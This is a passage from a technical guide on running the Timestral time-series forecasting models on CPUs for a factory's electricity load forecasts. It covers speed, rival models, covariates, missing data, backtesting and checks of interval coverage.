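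All these figures are for one series with 2,048 steps of history. Longer histories take longer to process, nearly in proportion to their length. On 8 threads, a forecast from 32,768 steps takes 119 ms with Timestral-5M and 1.3 seconds with Timestral-209M. Petralia and colleagues report that this is 9 to 12 times as long as a forecast from 2,048 steps. For Timestral-5M, that implies about 13 ms at 2,048 steps, but their table gives 17 ms, so the smallest model's timings seem to vary by a few milliseconds between tests.

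At 32,768 steps, each pass has 1,027 tokens, about 15 times as many as before, and more than 200 times as many pairs to compare. The increase in time isn't steeper because those comparisons still make up less than a tenth of the operations in Timestral-209M and roughly a quarter in Timestral-5M. The larger multiplications also keep the cores busier, so the time grows less than the number of operations. If throughput fell by the same factor by which single-forecast latency rose, the utility would need about 370 cores instead of 32 to run Timestral-209M with the longest history.

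The factory can spare the 1.3 seconds. The utility needs to know how much the extra history improves accuracy, and results from a rival model suggest that this varies. *TiRex-2* (Podest, Pichler and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of the model with 8,192 and 2,048 steps of context. With the shorter context, the error (MASE) was 2.2% higher on GIFT-Eval, but the score on fev-bench was almost the same.

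A longer horizon adds less computation. A forecast of 1,024 steps needs 32 prediction tokens instead of 3, which raises the total per pass from 67 to 96 and the arithmetic by 43%.

Forecasting 32 related series together takes 7 to 15 times as long as forecasting one. With Timestral-209M on 8 threads, that is between 0.8 and 1.7 seconds. The joint forecast does at least as much arithmetic as 32 separate forecasts, but it takes less time because it spreads the fixed overhead across the series and uses the cores more fully. A batch of 32 unrelated series saves time in the same way, so the reason to forecast related series jointly is accuracy.

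Covariates whose future values are known, such as a production schedule, take more processor time than additional targets. Petralia and colleagues found that forecasting one target with seven such covariates takes 1.7 to 2.0 times as long as forecasting eight targets. Each of these covariates has 70 tokens instead of 67, because it includes three for the coming day, but this adds only 4% to the total, which is too little to explain the difference. The report gives no other explanation. A user who wants to add many covariates to many series should time that exact combination rather than scale up from the figures for a single series.

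### Other models on a CPU

Pretrained forecasting models that run well without a GPU existed before Timestral. IBM's Tiny Time Mixers, from 2024, have about 1 million parameters each and run on a CPU, according to TS-Arena's *TinyTimeMixer (TTM)* page. Khwaja and colleagues recommend the 4-million-parameter Toto 2.0 model for edge deployment, which means running it on small computers near the data's source.

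Larger models manage it too. NXAI's *TiRex on the Edge* (2026) reports tests on an industrial PC with a dual-core Intel Core i7-6600U. Each model forecast 32 steps of one series from a context of 2,048 steps:

| Model | Time per forecast | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| TiRex | 0.093 s | 0.488 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.309 s | 0.485 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 2.35 s | 0.490 |
| PatchTST-FM | 13.8 s | 0.483 |

NXAI makes TiRex, so it had an interest in the result, but the test shows that Chronos-2, with 120 million parameters, runs in a third of a second on a modest two-core machine. The four models are almost equally accurate, but the slowest takes 148 times as long as the fastest. Someone who tried only PatchTST-FM might conclude that such models need a GPU.

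These times can't be compared with Timestral's, because the horizon was a third as long and the processor had 2 cores instead of 48. The Raspberry Pi measurements by Pichler and colleagues, several of whom work at NXAI, can't be compared with Timestral's either. In their shortest test, each model received one patch and forecast the next. Chronos-2 took 262 ms, TiRex-2 120 ms, the 22-million-parameter Toto 2.0 model 110 ms, and a 28-million-parameter version of Chronos-2 72 ms. With a window of 2,048 steps, which is about three weeks of 15-minute readings, the Toto model took 141 ms and TiRex-2 took two to three times as long. So a single-board computer can forecast from that many readings in a fraction of a second if the model is small.

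Pichler and colleagues mention published timings for Tiny Time Mixers, but these are for batches of 32 on server-class hardware, which is also a different task. The closest evidence for TimesFM-3 is its predecessor's time of 2.35 seconds, but the newer model has a different design and about 130 million more parameters. Khwaja and colleagues report that the 313-million-parameter Toto 2.0 model is about as fast as Chronos-2 for a horizon of 1,024 steps, but they don't say whether this was on a CPU.

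Petralia and colleagues timed only their own models, so the fairest comparison available is the amount of arithmetic each model requires. The next table shows this for the factory's day-ahead forecast, again counting two operations per parameter per token. The figures for other developers' models are estimates from their parameter counts and patch lengths, and assume a single pass. TimesFM-3's patch length of 32 steps comes from Google Research's *TimesFM 3.0 (PyTorch)* page.

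| Model | Parameters in use | Tokens, all passes | Operations | GIFT-Eval MASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timestral-5M | 4.2M | 134 | 1.1 billion | 0.7049 |
| Toto-2.0-22M | 22M | 67 | 2.9 billion | 0.7188 |
| TiRex-2 | 38.4M | 67 | 5.1 billion | 0.6973 |
| Timestral-28M | 25.2M | 134 | 6.8 billion | 0.6780 |
| Timestral-123M | 116.9M | 134 | 31 billion | 0.6589 |
| Chronos-2 | 120M | 134 | 32 billion | 0.6978 |
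| TimesFM-3 | 331M | about 66 | 44 billion | 0.6668 |
| Timestral-209M | 201.7M | 134 | 54 billion | 0.6575 |

Symmetric averaging requires a second pass, which reduces the advantage that Timestral's small size suggests. TiRex-2 has 82.5 million parameters, three times as many as Timestral-28M, but it needs less arithmetic for a single series. It makes one pass and, as Podest and colleagues explain, skips the 44.1 million parameters used only to relate several series. Chronos-2 also makes one pass in this count, but its patches are half as long as Timestral's, so it processes the same number of tokens.

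Even so, none of the other models in the table both needs less arithmetic and has a lower error than any of the four Timestral models. Timestral-123M needs about as much arithmetic as Chronos-2 and has a 5.6% lower error. If a rival's benchmark score also relied on a second pass, the comparison would favour Timestral even more.

The number of operations is only a rough guide to how long a forecast takes, though. By the same count, TimesFM-2.5 needs somewhat fewer operations than Chronos-2 for NXAI's task, yet it took 7.6 times as long. How well the software uses the processor can matter more than the number of operations, and Timestral's published times come from compiled code in bfloat16. Anyone choosing between two models for a CPU should time both on the intended machine, with the same history, horizon, batch size and number format. The weights of all the models in the table can be downloaded,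 so this takes a few hours at most.

TiRex-2's design gives it an advantage when a monitoring system has to update its forecast continually from a long history. A sensor that reports every second, for example, produces more than a million readings in 12 days. TiRex-2 is a recurrent network, so it summarises the past in a state of fixed size and only has to process the newest patch. Pichler and colleagues measured about 120 ms per update on the Raspberry Pi, whether the model had processed a few thousand steps or a million. It also stayed accurate when given the full history of ten long benchmark tasks, while the other eight configurations lost accuracy when given more context than they were trained on.

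As far as Petralia and colleagues describe, Timestral processes its whole context again for each forecast. In principle, it could reuse most of that work between forecasts of the same series, because its context tokens never depend on later ones. When a new patch is complete, the network would then process one new context token and three prediction tokens instead of 67 tokens. Pichler and colleagues added a cache of this kind to the Toto models and TimesFM-2.5.

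TiRex-2's advantage also takes some effort to use. It updates its stored state one 32-step patch at a time, which with 15-minute readings means once every eight hours. NXAI's *TiRex-2* page lists streaming and optimised inference for industrial PCs as features of a separate Pro version. The factory needs a forecast every 15 minutes at most, and recomputing each one from scratch with Timestral-209M takes one core about a third of a second.

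## Supplying history, related series and covariates

Timestral-209M takes a third of a second per forecast, so the factory has time to give it more input than three weeks of load readings. It can add a longer history, readings from related machines, and information known in advance, such as the production schedule. The model has no other source of information about the site, so the choice of inputs can affect accuracy more than model size does, and some inputs make forecasts worse.

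### How much calendar time the context covers

The longest context in Timestral's training was 32,768 steps. How far back it reaches depends on the interval between readings:

| Interval | 2,048 steps | 32,768 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 34 minutes | 9 hours |
| 1 minute | 34 hours | 23 days |
| 15 minutes | 21 days | 341 days |
| 30 minutes | 43 days | 1.9 years |
| 1 hour | 85 days | 3.7 years |
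| 1 day | 5.6 years | 90 years |

At 15-minute intervals, the longest context is 24 days short of a year. If the manager asks for a ten-day forecast on 23 December, the history starts in mid-January and doesn't include the factory's previous Christmas closure. Even a full year would show each season only once, which isn't enough to tell an annual pattern from a one-off change.

A small test suggests that the amount of history supplied can matter a lot. In *Mistral's Timestral is #1 by 0.003 MASE*, slabb (2026) ran three of the four sizes on recent Paris weather. With one summer of context, Timestral-209M did worse than repeating the previous day. With three years, it beat every baseline by a third, and the smallest model did as well as the largest. This is one user's result for one city, but weather has a strong annual cycle, which a single summer doesn't show.

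The simplest remedy is coarser sampling. If the manager averages each hour's four readings, the context reaches back 3.7 years and includes three Christmas shutdowns. But the averages hide short peaks. An hour with readings of 400, 410, 520 and 390 kW averages 430 kW, so the hourly series doesn't show that the load exceeded the 500 kW grid connection. Forecasting each hour's highest reading keeps the peaks but doesn't give the energy consumed.

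The manager could also keep the 15-minute readings and add the load from 364 days earlier as a second input. Those values are available for the whole horizon, and the weekdays match because 364 is a multiple of seven. Fixed-date holidays shift by a day, so the manager would have to align them by date. Nobody has published a test of this with Timestral, so the manager should compare it with the hourly version.

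More history isn't always better. If the factory switched from two shifts to three in June, readings from before June describe a different operation. The longest context also takes about ten times as long to process as three weeks of history.

### Three roles for a series

Mistral illustrates the choice of inputs with a pump in an industrial plant. Its vibration, temperature and pressure affect one another, so the plant can forecast all three together. Each series in such a group has one of three roles:

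- A **target** is a series to forecast, here the vibration, the temperature and the pressure.
- A **past-only covariate** informs the forecast, but its values stop at the present. The current drawn by the pump's motor is an example, if nobody needs a forecast of it.
- A **known-future covariate** also has values for the horizon, as a production schedule or a list of planned shutdowns does.

Supplying the production schedule as a known-future covariate lets the model account for the extra vibration from a heavy run, which could otherwise fall outside the forecast interval and set off an alert.

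Attention between series works like attention along time, except that each token draws on the other series' tokens at the same patch position. The vibration token for Tuesday morning can draw on Tuesday morning's temperature, but not directly on Monday's. For a delayed effect, attention along time first brings Monday's information into Tuesday's temperature token, and attention between series then brings it into Tuesday's vibration token. The order in which the user lists the series makes no difference.

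### Which series can draw on which

The roles determine where the tokens that hold observed or known values can get information. These are the rules in the *Timestral* report:

| Role | Other series it can draw on | Patches of its own series it can draw on |
|---|---|---|
| Target | All | Current and earlier |
| Past-only covariate | Past-only and known-future covariates | Current and earlier |
| Known-future covariate | Known-future covariates only | All, including the horizon |

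The model can use later patches of a known-future covariate because planned events often have effects before they happen. If operators warm up the pump before an evening run, its temperature on Tuesday morning depends on Tuesday evening's schedule.

This freedom could also let answers leak into the forecasts during training. Suppose the network has to forecast Tuesday evening's vibration from data up to Monday evening. The measured vibration for Tuesday evening is already in the network as a context token, because forecasts of later patches in the same training series use it. If the schedule could draw on the vibration series, the measurement could reach the forecast by this route:

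1. The schedule's token for Tuesday evening draws on the vibration token for Tuesday evening, which contains the measurement.
2. The schedule's token for Monday evening draws on the schedule's token for Tuesday evening.
3. The vibration token for Monday evening draws on the schedule's token for Monday evening.
4. The prediction token for Tuesday evening draws on the vibration token for Monday evening and receives the value it is supposed to forecast.

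Timestral blocks the first step because the network needs the other three for legitimate information. Without this rule, the network could reach a very low training error by copying the values it is supposed to predict, then fail in the plant, where tomorrow's measurements don't exist yet. The rule also stops the schedule from using past-only covariates, whose future values are also unavailable.

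Past-only covariates contain no future values, so deriving them from the targets would not cause such a leak. Petralia and colleagues still exclude this because they treat covariates as exogenous, meaning that covariates influence the targets but don't respond to them.

Some covariates respond to the target. Suppose the target is a pump's temperature, and a valve opens to let in more cooling water when the pump gets hot. If the plant supplies the water flow as a past-only covariate, the model computes the flow's tokens without using the temperature, so those tokens can't reflect that the valve is about to open. The model can still learn the effect, but only through the temperature tokens, which draw on both series. The user can avoid this restriction by declaring the flow a target and ignoring its forecast, since targets can draw on each other. The *Timestral* report doesn't test whether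 the restriction affects accuracy, so it is worth trying both roles for any series that reacts to the target.

### How much covariates help

There is no ablation of Timestral's covariate handling, so the best evidence comes from Meyer and colleagues, who ran t0-alpha with and without covariates on the 42 fev-bench tasks that have them. On the 30 tasks with known-future covariates, using them raised the skill score from 36.7% to 43.0%, which means 10% less error. On the 12 tasks with only past covariates, the score rose from 32.9% to 35.6%, or 4% less error.

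Results for individual tasks vary widely around the averages. For German electricity prices, the grid operator's day-ahead forecasts of demand and of solar and wind generation cut the error by 51%. For a drugstore chain's daily sales, planned promotions, holidays and opening days cut the error by 43%. But covariates made the forecasts worse on 11 of the 30 tasks with known-future values. The largest increase in error, 15%, was for electricity data at 15-minute intervals with weather covariates, which is close to the factory's case. The manager should therefore keep a covariate only if it improves forecasts of past days.

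Covariates must also line up in time with the target. When Meyer and colleagues shifted the demand and generation forecasts in the German task by 16 hours, the error roughly doubled. Smaller shifts raised the error less. One avoidable cause of misalignment is combining a schedule in local time with sensor readings in universal time.

Current models seem to struggle with leading indicators, which are covariates whose changes come before the target's. Stein (2026), in *Foundations without Fundamentals*, tested Chronos-2, Toto and Moirai on simple artificial series that should have been almost perfectly predictable. The models often forecast poorly when they had to rely on a leading indicator. They also made too little use of leading indicators in real sensor data. Fine-tuning Chronos-2 improved its forecasts for some patterns but worsened them for others.

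Stein's results may not carry over to Timestral, but users can make its task easier. If a change in production affects the pump's temperature two hours later, they can shift the schedule by eight steps so that each change lines up with its effect. A sensor that leads the target by two hours is less useful for a day-ahead forecast, because the readings available so far directly inform only the first two hours.

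### Holidays, weekdays and machine states

Timestral can infer the weekly cycle from the load, but without dates it can't identify next Thursday as a public holiday. The user has to supply holidays as a known-future covariate, for example a series that is 1 during holidays and 0 otherwise. *CITRAS* (2025), a paper on another forecasting model that uses covariates, shows why such flags are useful with hourly electricity demand in Panama, which tends to be lower on holidays and weekends. In the same data, humidity is only weakly related to demand, and its fluctuations could mislead a model.

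A flag is most useful if the history contains earlier examples of the event it marks. With ten public holidays a year, three weeks of context often contain none, so the model has no data on how a holiday affects this factory. The 341-day context contains about nine. A single flag for all holidays on which the factory closes gives the model more examples than a separate flag for each.

Some inputs have more than two categories, such as whether a machine is running, idle or under maintenance. Coding these states as 0, 1 and 2 would imply that idle lies halfway between the other two. Mistral says in its announcement that Timestral accepts categories directly, but the technical report explains only how it handles numbers and binary flags. Timestral rescales numbers but leaves binary known-future covariates unchanged.

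A safe approach is to use one binary series per category, which gives three series for the machine's state and seven for the day of the week. Known-future covariates take a lot of processor time, so if the factory works the same hours from Monday to Friday, a single weekend flag is better than seven daily series. Whether a covariate is known-future or past-only depends on what the plant knows in advance. Planned maintenance is known-future, but the recorded state of the machine is past-only because it includes breakdowns.

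The model receives no timestamps, so the readings must be evenly spaced. If a data logger takes a reading every 15 minutes and skips the row when one fails, four failures in one night misalign the days before and after by an hour. The user has to restore the missing rows and leave their values empty. The same applies in spring, when clocks go forward and a series in local time lacks an hour.

### Missing readings

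For each missing reading, Timestral sets the value to zero and the missing-value flag to 1. The flag is not set for an observed zero, so the network can treat an hour without sales differently from an hour without data.

This only works if the user marks the gaps correctly. Suppose the factory's meter fails for a day and the database records 96 zeros. If the true mean is 310 kW and the standard deviation is 85 kW, the false zeros lower the mean of the 2,048 readings to 295 kW and raise the standard deviation to 106 kW. They also look like a sudden shutdown that might happen again. If the user marks the readings as missing, Timestral leaves them out of both statistics. Similarly, a shop that runs out of umbrellas should mark umbrella sales as missing for that period if it wants to forecast demand.

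Meyer and colleagues measured the cost of gaps by deleting parts of the history on 12 GIFT-Eval tasks. The table shows how much the error (CRPS) rose:

| Model | Half missing, scattered | Half missing, in blocks | Three quarters missing, scattered | Three quarters missing, in blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t0-alpha | 31% | 28% | 56% | 42% |
| Chronos-2 | 18% | 11% | 27% | 22% |
| TiRex | 32% | 17% | 50% | 36% |

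Scattered gaps reduced accuracy more than long ones because they affect every patch, while a long outage leaves most patches complete. Timestral wasn't tested, but it also uses patches, so it may show the same pattern. Chronos-2 lost the least accuracy, partly because it forecast related series together and could use one to make up for gaps in another. A plant with unreliable sensors therefore has an extra reason to supply readings from several of them. Forecasts of high-frequency series lost little accuracy with any of the models, so the factory needn't worry about a few hours of missing data.

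### Tomorrow's weather in yesterday's test

Attention rules can't protect against a covariate that the user has labelled wrongly, which is easy to do with weather. Suppose the manager tests how Timestral would have forecast last Monday, and supplies Monday's measured temperatures from the database as a known-future covariate. On Sunday night the factory had only a weather forecast, so the test gives the model information it will never have in use, and its errors come out too small.

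In *TimesFM-3 turns the forecast cutoff into an API boundary*, Nakamura (2026) describes finding this gap while planning the inputs for a load forecast. The weather column had a timestamp for the weather but not for when the weather forecast was issued. He recommends storing both times, along with when each value became available, and using only values that were available when the load forecast would have been made.

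Suppose that each degree adds 6 kW of cooling load and that day-ahead temperature forecasts have errors with a standard deviation of 2 °C. The temperature errors then add an error with a standard deviation of 12 kW to the load forecast. If the forecast's other errors have a standard deviation of 16 kW and are independent of the temperature errors, the total in real use is √(16² + 12²) = 20 kW. A test that uses actual temperatures shows only 16 kW.

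The intervals can also be too narrow if the history contains measured temperatures and the horizon contains forecast ones, because the load follows measured temperatures more closely than forecasts. If a model bases its 90% interval on the 16 kW error in the history, the interval will contain only about 81% of outcomes. It is better to fill the history with old weather forecasts, issued about as far ahead as the ones available for the horizon, so that the model can estimate how reliable they are. If the factory has no archive of forecasts, it can supply measured temperatures as a past-only covariate and start saving forecasts now.

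Production schedules can cause the same problem. If the pump breaks down on Tuesday afternoon and someone later enters the stoppage in the schedule, a model tested on Tuesday's data will appear to predict the breakdown. Nakamura solves this by keeping the version of the schedule that was in force at the time.

### Covariates in other models

Chronos-2, TimesFM-3 and t0 also accept both kinds of covariate, but they relate the series differently. Chronos-2 has attention between series in every block. It doesn't need Timestral's protection against leaks, because each training example has a single starting point and the target's future values never enter the network.

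Jain and Sen explain that TimesFM-3 keeps the values of known-future covariates visible over the horizon and hides those of the other series. According to Nakamura, attention within each series is causal. If that includes known-future covariates, information can't travel backwards through the schedule, which also rules out the leak. But then the forecast for Tuesday morning can't use Tuesday evening's schedule.

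The t0 models are the closest to Timestral. Their known-future covariates can attend to later time steps but not to other series, while their targets and past-only covariates can attend to each other. The t0 models also add a learned label to each token to mark its series' role, whereas in Timestral the role affects only the attention rules and the rescaling.

Toto 2.0 has attention between series only in its final block. Petralia and colleagues mention support for both kinds of covariate in Chronos-2 but not in Toto 2.0. The skill scores that Meyer and colleagues collected, based on scaled quantile loss, suggest that this matters:

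| Model | 42 fev-bench tasks with covariates | All 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 48.2% | 48.7% |
| Chronos-2 | 47.0% | 47.3% |
| t0-beta | 46.2% | 46.7% |
| Toto-2.0-2.5B | 38.8% | 44.4% |

These figures imply a skill score of about 48% for Toto-2.0-2.5B and 47.5% for Chronos-2 on the 58 tasks without covariates, so Toto trails Chronos-2 overall only because of the 42 tasks with covariates. Timestral-209M scores 50.4% on all 100 tasks, but Petralia and colleagues don't report a separate score for those 42. A user with a good production schedule has reason to prefer a model that can use it over Toto 2.0, but these scores can't show whether Timestral uses it best.

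## Testing Timestral on one's own data

A backtest measures how well Timestral forecasts the factory's own meter readings, which average scores on public benchmarks can't show. The manager runs the model as if on past dates, gives it only the information available on each date, and compares the forecasts with the actual readings.

### Which dates to test on

The safest test data are readings from after 15 October 2026, the day Mistral released the models, because the released models can't have been trained on them. This matters most for public data such as weather or grid demand, because Mistral doesn't list the real series it trained on. Ebrahim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Marcel Meyer and others that examined 401 datasets used to evaluate 22 pretrained models. Only about 6% of the datasets had never appeared in any model's training data.

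Little-known data are the next best choice. In *The quest for a fair TimeGPT benchmark*, Graser (2025) suspected that the commercial model TimeGPT had trained on a popular dataset of bicycle use in New York. For a fairer test, Graser found bike-share records from Vienna on Austria's open-data portal. But those records date from 2019, so TimeGPT could have trained on them too.

If the factory has never shared its meter readings, Mistral can't have trained on them, so the manager can also use readings from before the release. The year before the release is best used to choose the inputs, context length and model size, and the days since the release, of which 50 were complete by 5 December, for a single final check of the chosen setup. The setup that does best in the first period usually does so partly by luck, so its error there is probably lower than it would be on new data.

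The forecasting system *TW3Cast* shows how much luck can matter. A tournament that used backtests to choose a model for each of GIFT-Eval's 97 configurations reached a mean rank of 38.0. Using the best single model throughout gave a better rank of 33.8, but nobody could be sure of picking that model in advance. The complete system, which also used fine-tuned models and blends, reached 19.4. Under its rules, a model must win by a larger margin if it trained on the series being forecast, which is sensible when comparing pretrained models on public data.

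### Running the forecasts

The manager makes one forecast for each midnight in the test period, using only readings from before that midnight and the production schedule as it stood then. If the factory has to order the next day's electricity by noon, the forecasts should start at noon instead. Each forecast then covers 144 steps, and only the last 96 count towards the score.

Starting a forecast every hour instead of every day would produce 24 times as many forecasts but not 24 times as much evidence, because one unusual afternoon would affect up to 24 of them. When Ebrahim and colleagues tested overlapping periods on real monthly data, they averaged each series' errors and then counted each series once.

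A reasonable first set of tests uses contexts of 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 steps, each with Timestral-28M and Timestral-209M. At the published speeds, running all six combinations for 365 midnights on eight threads should take less than half an hour. The longest context needs 341 days of readings before the first test date.

Symmetric averaging doubles the computation, so a user who is short of processor time can also try leaving it out. Ebrahim and colleagues turned on the same kind of averaging in TimesFM-3, along with a rule against negative forecasts for non-negative series. Together, the two changes lowered the error (MASE) by only 0.6% on 1,000 monthly series. The effect on Timestral may differ.

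### What to compare the forecasts with

The factory needs two versions of seasonal naive, one that repeats yesterday and one that repeats the same day last week. The first will do badly on Mondays and Saturdays, so a model that beats only that version may have learned only that weekends differ from weekdays.

The next comparison is with a fitted classical model such as ARIMA. A weekly season of 672 quarter-hours is awkward to fit, so the manager can subtract the load one week earlier from each reading, fit an ordinary ARIMA to the differences, and add the load from a week earlier back to the forecasts. Automatic ARIMA took Ebrahim and colleagues 2.4 seconds per series on one core, with only 96 values in each series. That is several times as long as Timestral-209M needs for a forecast from 2,048 readings.

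Classical software can also fail without warning. On one set of seasonal series, Ebrahim and colleagues got a MASE of 2.41 from automatic exponential smoothing in one package and 1.04 from the same method in another, because the first package had chosen a poor value for one parameter. A fitted model that loses to seasonal naive probably has a similar problem, so beating it is little evidence that Timestral forecasts well.

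The third comparison is with another pretrained model, such as Chronos-2, on the same dates and inputs. If both do badly, the cause is more likely the data than Timestral.

These comparisons should all measure what matters to the factory. For electricity purchases, that is the cost of the shortfalls and surpluses that result if it buys the amount forecast at the 0.80 quantile.

To judge whether a difference between two models is real, the manager can calculate it for each day and see how much it varies. Suppose Timestral-28M's average error is 0.5 kW larger than Timestral-209M's, and the daily differences have a standard deviation of 3 kW. If the days are independent, the standard error over 50 days is 3/√50 = 0.42 kW, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Over 365 days, the standard error is 0.16 kW, and the larger model is clearly better. Fifty days are enough to show a large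 gain over seasonal naive, but seldom enough to choose between two model sizes.

### Checking the intervals

The *Timestral* report has no figures on interval coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside a predicted interval, so users have to measure it themselves. If 1,700 of 2,000 readings fall inside their 90% intervals, coverage is 85%, and the intervals were too narrow over that period.

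It is harder to say whether the interval will stay too narrow. If the 2,000 outcomes were independent, a correct 90% interval would contain 1,800 of them on average, with a standard deviation of √(2,000 × 0.9 × 0.1), or about 13. A shortfall of 100 would be more than seven standard deviations, far too large to be due to chance.

But neighbouring errors are not independent. If someone leaves a furnace on overnight, the load may stay above the interval for 30 quarter-hours in a row, and one event produces 30 misses. Suppose a miss in one quarter-hour has a correlation *r* of 0.9 with a miss in the next, and the correlation fades steadily with distance. The variance of the count then grows by a factor of about

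(1 + r) / (1 − r) = 1.9 / 0.1 = 19.

The 2,000 readings contain only as much information about coverage as 105 independent ones. The standard deviation of the count rises from 13 to 58, so a shortfall of 100 is 1.7 standard deviations. A correct interval would fall at least that far short about one time in 20.

The manager can calculate coverage for each day separately and treat each day as one observation, without knowing the correlation. The 2,000 readings span about 21 days. If daily coverage has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the standard error of the average is 15/√21 = 3.3 points, so 85% is not clearly different from 90%. With a year of forecasts, the standard error drops to 0.8 points, and the same 85% would leave little doubt that coverage is below 90%. If a heatwave or a rush order affects several days in a row, whole weeks are a safer unit.

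The total can hide errors that cancel out, so the manager should also split the count:

- **By side.** About 100 of the 2,000 readings should lie below the interval and 100 above it. If 70 lie below and 230 above, the model mainly underestimates high loads, which is the costly direction for a factory that buys in advance.
- **By distance.** For TimesFM-3's 80% intervals, Ebrahim and colleagues found coverage of 78.8% over the first 12 steps and 76.0% over steps 25 to 48.
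- **By situation.** Nights, weekends and production hours may differ. Across 36 groups of simulated series, TimesFM-3's 80% intervals had nearly the right coverage on average, but in single groups it ranged from 58% to 92%.

An interval's quality depends on its width as well as its coverage, because a very wide interval contains almost every outcome. In the same study, the classical models' 80% intervals contained at least 97% of outcomes after a sudden jump in level, but they were about twice as wide as TimesFM-3's. The pinball loss penalizes both width and misses. On real monthly data, TimesFM-3 had the lowest pinball loss of six methods, even though its 80% intervals contained only 76.5% of outcomes.

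If the intervals are consistently too narrow, the manager can easily correct them by adding to each side the smallest margin that would have brought 90% of past outcomes inside. If that margin is 9 kW, the interval for 18:00 widens from 368–471 kW to 359–480 kW. The manager should calculate the margin from the earlier test period, then check whether it works on the 50 days since the release.

### One developer's trial

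Timestral has had few outside tests. Si Salem and colleagues rank it, but they use public benchmarks. The only published trial on fresh data so far appears to be one that the developer Sam Labbé posted under the name slabb on 20 October 2026, five days after the release.

Labbé compared three of the four sizes with one-line baselines on two kinds of data. The first was a series from a generator whose rule Labbé knew, which lets a tester work out the best possible forecast and measure how far the model falls short of it. The second was recent Paris weather. Timestral-209M did worse than simply repeating yesterday's weather when given one summer of context, but it beat every baseline by a third when given three years, and the smallest model did as well as the largest.

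The result for context is plausible, because a single summer doesn't show the annual cycle. If Labbé used the summer of 2026, the data may also have been misleading. According to Météo-France's *Bilan climatique de l’été 2026 (juin-juillet-août)* (2026), that summer was the hottest in France since 1900, at 3.6 °C above normal. Nothing in the model's input would have shown that the season was extreme. Tests on data from other years and cities would show whether the failure is typical.

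The evidence on model size is weaker. On GIFT-Eval, Timestral-5M has about 7% more error than Timestral-209M. If the largest model beats a baseline by 33%, a model with 7% more error beats it by 28%, and the two can look the same in a small trial. Labbé used one-line baselines, so it is also unclear whether a fitted seasonal model would have done as well with three years of data. The trial is a good reason to test several context lengths, but not to choose the smallest model without testing it on one's own data.

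### TimesFM-3 against classical models

Ebrahim and colleagues ran a much larger test of TimesFM-3, one of Timestral's closest rivals. They generated 7,200 series from nine known processes, with 24, 48, 96 or 200 past values and 12 steps to forecast. This gave 36 scenarios of 200 series each. No model could have seen these series before, and the researchers fixed the main methods and measures before producing any forecasts.

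TimesFM-3 had the lowest average error in 16 scenarios, automatic ARIMA in 10, and four other classical methods in the remaining 10. The larger difference was in the worst cases. In its weakest scenario, TimesFM-3 had 31% more error than the most accurate method. Each classical method had at least one scenario in which its error was 2.2 times the lowest or more. The results depended strongly on the type of series:

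| Series | Most accurate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Drifting seasonal pattern, 2 cycles of history | Seasonal naive | TimesFM-3 had 42% less error than ARIMA |
| Same pattern, 4 or more cycles | ARIMA | 21% to 24% less error than TimesFM-3 |
| Mostly zeros with occasional sales | Always forecasting zero | MASE of 0.67–0.72, against 0.68–0.78 for TimesFM-3 |
| Growth that has levelled off, 48 steps ahead | Repeating the last value | MASE of 1.11, against 8.37 for TimesFM-3 |

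ARIMA failed with two cycles of data because the software almost never fitted a seasonal model to so little history, though it could fit one with four cycles. ARIMA's lead on the seasonal series shrank when the researchers added outliers, and it disappeared at one of the three history lengths.

For 101 US economic series from January 2025 to June 2026, after TimesFM-3's documented training period, ARIMA's average MASE was 0.540 and TimesFM-3's was 0.607. The difference was not statistically significant. A few large misses raised TimesFM-3's average. In those cases it extended a recent movement, such as the 2024 interest rate cuts, much too far.

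Little of this applies directly to Timestral, which the study didn't include. TimesFM-3 was unusually reliable in the worst cases for a pretrained model. Chronos-2's worst error was 2.75 times the best method's and TiRex's was 2.24 times, no better than ARIMA's 2.22. The study's series were also short and had no covariates, whereas the factory has thousands of readings and a production schedule.

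The findings about classical models are more likely to carry over. A weekly ARIMA may be hard to beat when it has enough history, but three weeks of load contain only three weekly cycles. A fair test should therefore give it at least four weeks, and preferably more.

The study also gives a strong reason to test on one's own data. For each of 1,000 real series, Ebrahim and colleagues used the ten most similar simulated series to predict how TimesFM-3 would compare with ARIMA. Their predictions were no better than assuming the same result for every series.

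### When the forecasts are poor

A plot of forecasts against outcomes often shows more than an average error does. Flat forecasts of a load with an obvious daily cycle suggest a fault in the inputs, such as missing rows or a context that is too short. The manager can check by giving the model a clean, repeating wave of the same length. If that forecast is also flat, the fault is probably in the software setup, but it could be in the model, since Stein found that other pretrained models often forecast even simple periodic signals poorly.

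A flat forecast can be correct. If a shop sells no umbrellas on 70% of days and rain is unpredictable, the median forecast is zero every day. A shop that stocked to the median would have no umbrellas to sell, so it should use a higher quantile. To estimate total sales, it can average the quantiles. When Ebrahim and colleagues averaged TimesFM-3's nine quantiles for such series, the strong bias towards zero almost disappeared.

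**A missed annual cycle** produces errors in the same direction for weeks, such as forecasts that are too low throughout the autumn as heating demand rises. A larger model can't fix this if the history doesn't include a previous autumn. The manager should supply a longer context, hourly averages, or the load from 364 days earlier as a covariate. Adding only calendar information may not help. When Ebrahim and colleagues gave TimesFM-3 the month of the year as a covariate on seasonal series, the error rose in seven of eight scenarios.

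**Intervals that are too narrow** can result from inputs that are less accurate over the forecast horizon than in the history, such as forecast temperatures that follow measured ones. Another possible cause is training data with too little noise, as the *Timestral* report notes. Users can't change the training data, but they can widen the intervals by the margin from their backtest.

**If Timestral does no better than seasonal naive**, the remaining variation may be random, or it may depend on something missing from the model's inputs. If the largest errors fall on days with unusual production, the production schedule is the first covariate to try. If the errors have no visible pattern and neither ARIMA nor another pretrained model does better, seasonal naive is probably good enough for the point forecast. Timestral may still be worth using for its intervals.

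The factory should choose the inputs before the model size, because inputs can change the error by far more than the few percent that usually separate the sizes. It can then try a larger model and keep it if the gain is clear over many days and justifies the extra processor time. All four sizes share the same training recipe, so a failure that appears in both Timestral-28M and Timestral-209M probably won't go away with another size. If ARIMA or a rival model still has a lower error over the 50 days held back for the final check, by clearly more than day-to-day variation explains, the factory should use that instead. When there are thousands of meters and no time to examine each one, it may be better to accept a slightly higher error on some than to maintain a different method for every meter.

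## Checking the licence and the terms of deployment

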